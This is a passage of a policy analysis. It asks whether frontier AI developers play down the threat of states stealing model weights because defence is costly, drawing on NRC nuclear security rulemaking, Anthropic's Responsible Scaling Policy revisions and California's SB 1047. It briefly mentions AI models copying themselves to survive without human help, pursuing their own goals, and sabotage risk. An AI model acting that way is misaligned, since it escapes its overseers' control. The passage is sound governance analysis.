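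A company may even want a law that requires it to spend more on security than it otherwise would. If it builds an expensive facility and its competitors don't, it has to absorb the cost or charge more than they do. If they all have to build one, they can all raise their prices. So a company can oppose committing to strict security alone and still support it as a rule for the whole industry, without contradicting itself.

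Strict rules can also hurt smaller competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A duty that costs 900 million dollars a year takes 4.5 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue is 20 billion, and 90 percent if it is 1 billion. Such a burden could shut small firms out, as Mitch and colleagues warned. Some critics accuse the large AI companies of inflating threats to get such rules passed.

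That accusation is the reverse of the suspicion that companies play threats down, and the two cannot both explain a company's position on the same clause of a bill. Attributing a company's opposition to cost and its support to a wish to harm rivals explains nothing, because it would fit any position the company took. The details of a bill can help identify the motive. For example, a law that covers only the developers of the largest models does not burden the small companies it exempts, so a wish to harm small companies is a poor explanation for supporting it. The law could still harm the weakest of the large developers.

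### Nuclear power plants and enemy states

American regulators faced a similar question about nuclear power in the 1960s. In 1966 the utility Florida Power & Light applied for permission to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He said regulators should consider the probability of an attack between 1970 and 2011, when the reactors were expected to run, rather than the state of the world in 1967.

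The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, refused to consider the question. While the case was under way, it wrote its existing practice into a rule, which took effect in October 1967. The rule is still in force as section 50.13 of the federal energy regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). It does not require applicants to include design features or other measures specifically to protect a plant against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

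The Atomic Energy Commission gave three reasons for not requiring civilian companies to protect their nuclear plants against enemy attack. First, a company could not accurately predict what an enemy would do or design a plant to withstand it. Second, the country had always relied on its armed forces for such protection and shared the burden among all citizens. Third, much of the relevant information was secret, and what was available was unsuitable for a public hearing.

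Siegel went to court and lost. In *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had left the matter to the regulator. The judges accepted that an applicant had to prove its plant secure against the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but found no sign that Congress expected it to prove the plant secure against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984. They thought the regulator had essentially decided that such a burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy.

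The regulator excluded attacks by foreign states from what the utility had to defend against, explaining that such a defence was impracticable for a private company and was the government's responsibility. The ruling shows that an industry can escape a duty to defend against states without anyone denying the threat, in this case from Cuba. It does not show that the utility or its industry asked for the exemption, since the rule codified the regulator's existing practice.

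Terrorists raised a harder problem because they might be too strong for a private guard force but still fall short of a foreign army. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, requires nuclear plants to defend themselves against a "design basis threat". This threat model specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The NRC first issued one in the late 1970s, added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, and revised it again in April 2003 in response to the September 11, 2001 attacks.

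The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examined how the NRC made the 2003 revision. The office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called the process generally logical and well defined. NRC specialists studied intelligence on terrorist groups around the world and drafted a description of a stronger attacker. In January 2003 the NRC sent the draft to federal and state agencies and to the industry, and asked the industry what a private security force could reasonably defend against and what the defence would cost.

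The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to several parts of the draft. It argued that defending against one weapon would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site, then up to $2 million a year. It also said that some of the weapons, and the proposed size of the vehicle bomb, were characteristic of an enemy of the United States. If the NRC agreed, the 1967 rule would make defending against them the government's responsibility.

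| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | What the NRC's staff then recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely and the authorities would probably detect it; some sites lacked the land to keep it at a distance | The smaller size the industry had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
| Weapons | Cost, and resemblance to the weapons of an enemy state | Dropped several, but kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s | Removed two more, including that one |
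| Employee who violently helps the attackers | No cost-effective defence: $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, and $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but said that plants could reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |

The Government Accountability Office concluded that this process made it appear that the NRC had based some changes on what the industry found reasonable and feasible rather than on the terrorist threat. It did not conclude that the industry had caused the changes. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made a stronger claim in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying that the report detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry.

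NRC officials told the investigators that the changes resulted from further analysis of intelligence and of how reasonable the defences were. Some evidence supports this. The staff rejected some of the industry's objections, and the commissioners accepted the staff's figure for the number of attackers. Intelligence and law enforcement officials whom the investigators interviewed had no information that contradicted the NRC's reading. The industry was also paying for better security, and estimated that it had spent over $1.2 billion on improvements since September 2001, or more than $18 million per site.

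The removal of the last two weapons is harder to defend as a judgement about terrorists. The investigators thought the staff's intelligence analysis made a strong case for including them. One of the weapons had turned up in caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner said the weapons were typical of an enemy state. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to study whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. A third voted to include both, and told the investigators he favoured including one of them because he thought the defence was affordable. Cost or feasibility influenced commissioners on both sides of the vote.

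Investigators had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for explicit criteria on what a private force could reasonably be expected to resist. In its formal reply, the NRC (2006) rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" and said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict its judgement, and that the commissioners' written votes already explained their decisions. It also said that it had gathered comments while still analysing the threat only because it wanted to improve security quickly after September 2001. It had since returned to its usual practice of drafting its description of the threat before asking for comments. The Government Accountability Office later reported that the NRC had also taken the job of collecting the industry's comments away from the staff who assess the threat.

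The agency still defined the threat partly by what private companies had a duty to defend against. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the regulation that followed, described the threat as the set of attacker characteristics against which private security forces "should reasonably have to defend". It added cyberattacks but not attacks from the air, which the agency thought airport and airline security could best prevent. The official definition of the threat to a plant is therefore partly a description of terrorists and partly a decision about who should pay to stop them, so readers who take it for an intelligence estimate will underestimate the danger.

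The same argument returned in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to reduce the regulatory burden on plants while still giving reasonable assurance of security. In the press release *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the agency's chairman says the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) responds that the clear objective is to save reactor owners money. The agency lists lower costs among its aims, so the two sides disagree about whether the threat has changed enough to justify the savings.

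The nuclear case is an imperfect guide to model weights. A foreign air raid on a power plant would be an open act of war, which a country's armed forces can deter or repel by shooting down the aircraft. But they don't guard a company's network, and a foreign intelligence service can copy a file from it in secret. This makes the argument that the military already provides basic protection much weaker for AI developers. The argument about secrecy applies better, because governments know things about foreign spies that companies don't.

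### Four tests of a cost-driven position

A company's motive is hard to observe directly, but it has some visible effects. If cost is the real reason for what a company says about an attacker, four questions should help reveal it.

One test is whether a company changes its description of the attacker when costs change, without new intelligence. A foreign intelligence service does not become less skilled because the defence against it turns out to be more expensive. A company that describes a formidable attacker while the defence is a distant plan, and a modest one when it has to pay, should be able to say what it learned in between. During the NRC's 2003 revision, the agency studied the intelligence and heard the industry's cost estimates in the same months, so outsiders could not tell which had changed the staff's mind. A dated assessment of the attacker, written before anyone discusses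 costs, would let outsiders check whether the description changed afterwards. A company that keeps the same description but says it can no longer afford the defence passes this test, whatever one thinks of its decision.

**Do informed people who bear no cost judge differently?** The Department of Energy runs its own nuclear facilities and sets its own design basis threat. According to the Government Accountability Office, it used similar intelligence to the NRC's but included weapons that the NRC had left out, even for sites that faced the same danger of sabotage. This suggests something other than intelligence explained the difference. The department still pays for its guards with public money, so it was under some pressure to limit costs too. Disinterested experts are also rare in AI security. Even an official with no defences to sell may ask for too much if he would be blamed for a theft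 but doesn't pay to prevent one.

A company can object to a security duty or dispute the threat behind it. Cost is a good reason to object to the duty, but it is not evidence about what a foreign government intends or can do. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the duty when it complained that some sites lacked the land for barriers, and it disputed the threat when it claimed that a large vehicle bomb was improbable. Its argument that certain weapons belonged to an enemy state sounded like a description of the attacker, but the effect was to shift responsibility to the government. When a company is privately concerned about money but argues publicly about foreign spies, the mismatch is a reason for suspicion. A company that says it cannot afford the defence may still be acting in its own interest, but it does not change the public estimate of the danger.

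Nevo's proposal that the US government build and own the most secure data centres suggests a way to test whether cost affects a company's estimate of the danger. If a company had called state theft far-fetched and then found it urgent once someone else was paying, cost would be the obvious explanation. The offer would have to make up for slower research as well as the price of the buildings, because otherwise the company would still have a reason to play down the threat. The company's decision to accept or refuse would not show how likely it thought theft was, since it could sensibly accept free protection against an unlikely theft, or refuse because it did not want the government inside its laboratory.

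## What did frontier labs do when their own policies called for defence against states?

Anthropic promised to protect its most dangerous future models against theft by states, but withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. The promise was part of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first published in September 2023 and had issued in eight versions by May 2026. An employee who led the largest revision has also described in detail how the promise affected decisions inside the company, so outsiders can follow it from when it required little of the company until it threatened to become a heavy burden.

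### The promise of 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) set out a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired a model's abilities with the safeguards it would need. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, which called for protection against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

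For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could not steal them "without significant expense", but it gave no figure for that expense. RAND later put the budget of a standard state operation at up to $10 million, so a defence that forced a spy agency to spend a few million dollars might have met Anthropic's standard without preventing the theft.

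Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not because of ordinary competition. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out moving a model to a lower level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

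### Which attackers ASL-3 covered

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its promise to make theft expensive for states with a list of attackers it would defend against. The list covered criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that attack many targets with standard methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, keeps the list and names two groups that the ASL-3 standard does not have to stop. One is state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new method of attack or a recruited employee. The other is about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit software flaws nobody else knows about.

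Anthropic left these groups out because it expected tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, since a model that helps someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical weapon does little for a government that already employs weapons chemists. The argument is weaker for other uses, because a government might use the weights to speed up its own AI research or pass them to a domestic company. Anthropic was claiming that, for models below a certain level of ability, theft by a state would do little of the catastrophic harm its policy addressed. It did not claim that states would not try to steal the weights.

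In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats its security standard covers. Anthropic (2026) describes the change, version 2.2, as a minor revision to one footnote in the policy's online version history. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised footnote excludes all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whoever they work for.

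This change is larger than it sounds because of how Anthropic defines "sophisticated." The word applies to anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of hacking skill. Among employees, the standard covers only those who neither have such access nor can request it. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders who do have access, so a company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

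Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in the same month as it changed the footnote. The limits of what it could achieve in time are a likelier reason for the change than its argument about states. That argument does not explain the change, because the standard was supposed to keep the weights from criminal gangs, and an employee with access could sell them to one. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic for the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without its limits on outgoing data. Anthropic settled the disagreement in favour of the lower standard when it changed the footnote, though Karnofsky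 does not connect the two.

The table shows how the promised protection changed.

| Version | Non-state outsiders | States | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023), ASL-3 | Unlikely to succeed, apart from about ten groups with state-level resources | Can steal weights only at "significant expense" | A programme to detect disloyal employees |
| 2.0 and 2.1 (October 2024 to May 2025), ASL-3 | Covered, with the same exception | Covered only if they use broad, untargeted methods | Covered, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state |
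| 2.2 (May 2025), ASL-3 | As before | As before | Covered only if they cannot get access to systems that process weights |
| 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic's own plan | ASL-3 protection or better | Research projects on defence against the best-resourced attackers | Central records of AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour |
| 3.0, recommendation to the whole industry | Covered | Roughly RAND SL4 for the most dangerous models | Covered, up to and including the chief executive |

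Anthropic expected ASL-3, the level just below the one meant to stop states, to require 5 to 10 percent of all employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In a company of 2,000 people, that would be 100 to 200 jobs. Anthropic nevertheless judged afterwards that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

### When protection against states would have become compulsory

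Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to defend its weights against states if a model reached either of two capability thresholds. The first, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected such a model to require ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries". The second, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. These would require at least ASL-4 security, and possibly something stronger.

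Anthropic never wrote the ASL-4 standard in detail. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it later postponed the deadline, saying it would describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. But Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and advance planning, and that it would urge the whole industry to adopt them.

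Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, judged the evidence and then informed the board. The company had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. A developer in this position can still avoid the cost of defending against spies by finding that its model is not yet capable enough to require that defence.

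By then, competition had also become a possible excuse for lowering requirements. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a clause to this effect from the second generation of the policy. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

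### From a commitment to a recommendation

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" now appears only among the recommendations to the industry. That recommendation covers models that could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than any past catastrophe, and models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

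For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends protection against users and thieves backed by "top-tier states", and wants the defence to match the strongest plausible attacker, so it did not describe the attacker as weaker. If anything, SL4 is a low standard for that purpose, since RAND meant it to stop most standard state operations but not those a leading state prioritises most. A state that saw an automated researcher as the key to world power would surely make stealing it a top priority.

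Anthropic's own plan for such models is much less specific about results. The company promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, and to keep central records of all important AI development. Both could help, but completing the research would not necessarily enable Anthropic to stop those attackers. On 2 April, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching the projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the work itself.

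Anthropic kept a conditional version of the old promise. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model capable of such rapid research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make a strong argument for their own safety, Anthropic promises to match them or wait until it can. It has no duty to delay in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some have weak security. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

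### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that tests of model abilities had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic could introduce safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such evidence to persuade other companies or governments to do the same. The second reason is that governments had turned towards growth and competitiveness, so regulation was slow to help.

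Anthropic's third reason, the one most directly about security, is that a single company might find the safeguards for higher levels impossible to put in place. It cites RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5. That evidence does not quite fit the decision, because the standard Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations was SL4, which RAND described as demanding but did not call impossible. The judgement about SL5 is more relevant to the strongest models, for which Anthropic had said that ASL-4 might not be enough.

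Anthropic also rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, which it says would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that wanted to hide the cost problem could have used a loose definition to keep the words "protection against states" while quietly reducing what they required.

All three reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Anthropic says that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concludes that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society.

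A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this argument applies to theft. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and a foreign intelligence service has an independent 30 percent chance of stealing from each in a given year.

| Who improves security | Chance that the state obtains at least one model |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 66% |
| One company, to a 5% chance of theft | 53% |
| All three, to a 5% chance each | 14% |

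The company that acts alone bears the full cost and reduces the danger by only 13 percentage points. The benefit might be even smaller, because spies who failed at one company would probably try harder at the other two. But if that company's model is far better than the others, the state wants that one, and better security cuts the chance of losing it from 30 percent to 5 percent. The collective-action argument is therefore strong only when several companies have comparable models. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay when it has a significant lead follows the same logic, although the promise covers catastrophic risk in general.

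### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky helped the AI evaluation group METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began arguing for a revision of its policy the next month, and led the work on version 3.0. In his post, published the day that version was announced, he stresses that the views are his own and takes significant responsibility for the change.

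According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed programmes in that time unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or prioritised security so heavily that the effect was similar, for example by releasing models only in very limited settings. RAND's later design for a secure data centre without ordinary internet service is one such setting.

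Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should have accepted the delay. He believes that some companies not far behind would have treated a pause as an opportunity, and that without clear evidence of danger the public would have seen it as a false alarm. He generally aims to get as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", and he says openly that this means balancing risk reduction against commercial cost.

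Karnofsky thought the commitment had stopped producing useful work. As ASL-3 approached, the company had an urgent and fairly clear task. ASL-4 looked "daunting and abstract", and the company could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or improve security gradually and hope that the duty would not take effect soon. He also came to doubt that protecting weights should come before broader security work.

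Karnofsky says that if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either threshold, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have damaged the company severely, with little visible benefit to the public. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think the company actually made unreasonable calls.

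Karnofsky's account is direct testimony that the burden of defending against states can put pressure on a developer's judgement, but the pressure he describes fell on assessments of the company's own models and safeguards. He did not deny the threat from states or report any pressure to play it down. He objects to the defences, writing that if the best-resourced states made model weights a top target, the measures needed to stop them would be extreme and seem incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed.

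This is because the duty in the old policy depended only on what the model could do, regardless of how skilled foreign intelligence services were. An executive who wanted to avoid the cost could gain a lot from a favourable reading of a capability test, but nothing from arguing about spies. Under a law that sets a security standard for all large models, no test result exempts the company, so disputing the attacker's abilities may be one of the few ways left to reduce the cost.

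Test results left plenty of room for judgement. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold below AI R&D-5. It admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing AI R&D-4 would not have obliged Anthropic to defend against states. It required only the ASL-3 security already in place and a written case about the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The episode shows how subjective the more expensive decision at the next threshold would have been, though it is not evidence that Anthropic's decision was distorted.

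Karnofsky's account is more credible because it describes something embarrassing to his employer. But he is also defending a change that he spent a year arguing for, and the pressure he describes is one of his best arguments for it. He gives no example of a particular model or meeting, so outsiders cannot check his belief that the calls were reasonable.

He reports a fear that burdensome rules with modest benefits would annoy staff, lead them to follow the letter of the policy instead of its purpose, and turn people against safety work in general. He does not describe colleagues blocking security measures because they slowed research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that work on its safety goals sometimes requires sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

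### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a commitment it then abandoned. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi quotes him as saying that some also told him they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if they failed. Habryka thinks the promise helped them justify working there.

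In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka writes that he had always considered the ASL-4 commitment unachievable and had told Anthropic's employees so, but that almost all of them dismissed the objection. He accuses the company of overestimating its defences, which is almost the opposite of the suspicion that companies play down the threat from states. On his account, the exaggerated promise of security also led people outside the company to underestimate that threat. People who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China told him that theft would not undo the lead, because Anthropic had committed itself to preventing it.

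Another reader of Karnofsky's post asked whether Claude's use on classified government networks showed that strong protection was possible after all. A commenter replied that the government's copy was probably reasonably secure, but that the same weights were also in many data centres that had to be connected to the internet to serve customers. A thief needs only one copy and can target the least protected. The exchange is informal, but the commenter's point is consistent with RAND's advice to keep weights in as few places as possible, and it shows why protection against states is so expensive for a company with a large consumer business.

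The dispute about the promise itself is over what "commit" means. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once dismissed a critic's complaint that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, replying that the conditions were very clear and that the security conditions alone could trigger a pause. After the revision, he argued in the comments on Karnofsky's post that he had been describing the policy as it stood and had not promised that it would never change. Habryka answered that people haven't committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. He compared it to a website operator promising never to share private messages and then rewriting the privacy policy.

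Hubinger reads the text correctly, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Habryka's reading is closer to how people would naturally understand a public commitment to pause, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In his defence, he says that he never wanted careful companies to slow down alone, and that the policy was always meant to work by encouraging safeguards and preparing the way for regulation.

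Critics did not generally want Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. thezvi thinks it is better to abandon a commitment openly in advance than to break it quietly later, but argues that the company should still lose trust. He also worries that Anthropic will prepare even less without the prospect of having to stop. He quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Bowman thought the new commitments still carried some weight, partly because they gave outsiders more verifiable information about risks and safeguards.

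### What replaced the deadline

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analysed the revision for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments but did not lower any protection already in place. They describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic previously committed to strong future safeguards that it could reduce if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now commits to weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

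The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, as is usual with security, because the new rule then leaves the weak standard in place, whereas the old rule kept the strong one. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options once the old safeguards looked too costly. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they think less was lost than the wording suggests.

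The main new measure is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must describe its threat models, its safeguards and the remaining danger. In its announcement, the company says these reports will also address any gap between its actual security and its recommendations to the industry. If it does this candidly, the reports will provide a dated public record of which attackers it fears and which it can stop. Outsiders could then see whether its description of foreign spies changed when a bill or a budget made defending against them expensive.

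Anthropic still writes the reports and decides what to leave out. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 requires outside review only for reports that cover extremely capable models and have significant redactions. They add that the company could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals at a fairly low cost. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. That makes an independent check more likely, but an annual audit of the policy still covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its security would stop an attacker.

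Karnofsky expects the new system to make honesty easier. A company that must stop work if it reports a high risk has a reason to report a low one, and version 3.0 removes much of that penalty. It also removes the strongest reason to have the defences ready in time. Karnofsky thinks public embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet their goals. He concedes that these are weaker incentives than the threat of having to stop training, and that he cannot be confident they will work.

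### The other developers

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic's history does not show which attackers each of them has promised to stop. A company that never promised to stop states would have had no promise to withdraw, and would have attracted less criticism than Anthropic did.

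Williams and Freund nevertheless fear other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return. Karnofsky thinks there was little to lose, because he does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. If he is right, a company will keep a voluntary promise to defend against states only as long as the defence doesn't seriously delay its research, whatever it believes about foreign spies.

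## How did industry answer the security clause in California's SB 1047?

A legislature can make voluntary security promises legally binding, so that companies must keep them even when doing so is expensive. California came close in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering the most expensive AI models. Its security clause would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against skilled and well-funded attackers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

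A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Newsom as agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. No developer ever had to comply with the clause, but the bill's opponents spent months writing to legislators, which gave them a good opportunity to play down the threat from nation-states.

### What the clause required

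The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), requires a developer to adopt "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before it starts to train a covered model. These are meant to protect the model from unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe changes, and must be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

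The bill defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. It combines several methods, including hacking, physical attack and deception, usually to gain a lasting foothold in an organisation's systems and extract information or disrupt important work. The definition does not mention governments, so a rich criminal gang could meet it, but a foreign intelligence service fits it best. A developer therefore could not have complied simply by leaving states off its list of attackers. Anthropic left some state programmes off its own list in its ASL-3 standard the month after the veto.

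The clause did not specify how strong the protection had to be. The definition covers a state's routine operations as well as its few top-priority ones, although RAND sets out very different defences against the two. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the bill did not prescribe how to achieve adequate cybersecurity. Each developer would have had to decide what was appropriate for its own model, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. A developer that thought foreign spies had little interest in its model could have argued for cheaper protection without seeking a change in the law.

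### How the wording changed

The March 2024 version of the clause required developers to prevent the theft, misappropriation, malicious use and accidental release of model weights, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing. A developer was exempt if it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in the model, even before training.

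In June, an Assembly committee removed the words about theft and kept those about advanced persistent threats (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The deletion changed little, since a thief who copies the weights has gained unauthorised access, and the bill still required developers to report theft of weights to the state. The committee also abolished the exemption, which mattered more because the security clause then applied to every covered model.

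Before the bill passed in August, legislators added the word "reasonable" at the start of the clause. The bill's text does not record who asked for it. The word made the duty somewhat easier to meet, though the clause had already limited the protections to those appropriate to the risk.

### Which models it covered and what a violation would cost

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing power cost over $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The Assembly committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the clause was aimed at the next generation of models. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar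 amounts.

California's Attorney General would have enforced the bill in civil court. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the maximum fine would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Weak security alone would not have led to a fine. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, courts could have fined a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If a foreign service stole a model and did nothing visible with it, a court would have had to decide whether the theft alone posed such a risk. Courts could also have ordered a developer to change its behaviour or pay damages for harm.

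Even if a developer were certain to pay a $100 million fine, that would be small compared with the cost of the strongest defences, which IFP estimates at tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities. Damages could have been much larger, but someone would first have had to trace a particular harm to the stolen model. A company that cared only about penalties therefore had little reason to buy SL5 protection because of this bill, and less to gain from fighting the clause.

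### The argument that no network can keep out a spy

The most direct attack on the clause was a forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, published while the bill was on its way to the governor. Nothing in the post connects its writer to an AI developer, so it is weak evidence of what the industry thought. The post calls the clause the biggest of the bill's many flaws and argues that nobody can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because attackers can exploit both software and people. Its main example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, and it adds that intruders also get into the best-protected government agencies, banks and defence organisations.

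Much of the post is about who should pay for a successful attack. The writer complains that the bill holds the AI company responsible and ignores its suppliers, even though the attacker may have got in through one of them. The auditor required by the bill would become another supplier. A spy could break into the auditing firm and send the developer an infected attachment, which an employee would open because it came from the company's auditor. The security company whose product failed would owe little or nothing because its standard contract excludes most liability, and the writer cites the terms of CrowdStrike and Microsoft Defender as evidence. The writer concludes that the federal government should regulate software vendors before anyone regulates AI.

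This is the claim that theft cannot be prevented, one of the five positions a developer can take against a security duty. If anything, it overstates the abilities of foreign spies rather than understating them.

One commenter replied that the writer had misread the duty. According to this commenter, the clause called for protections appropriate to the risk, and a company that had them would not be in violation even if an attacker succeeded. Another commenter said the labs would pay a fine for failing to adopt the protections, not for falling victim to an attack.

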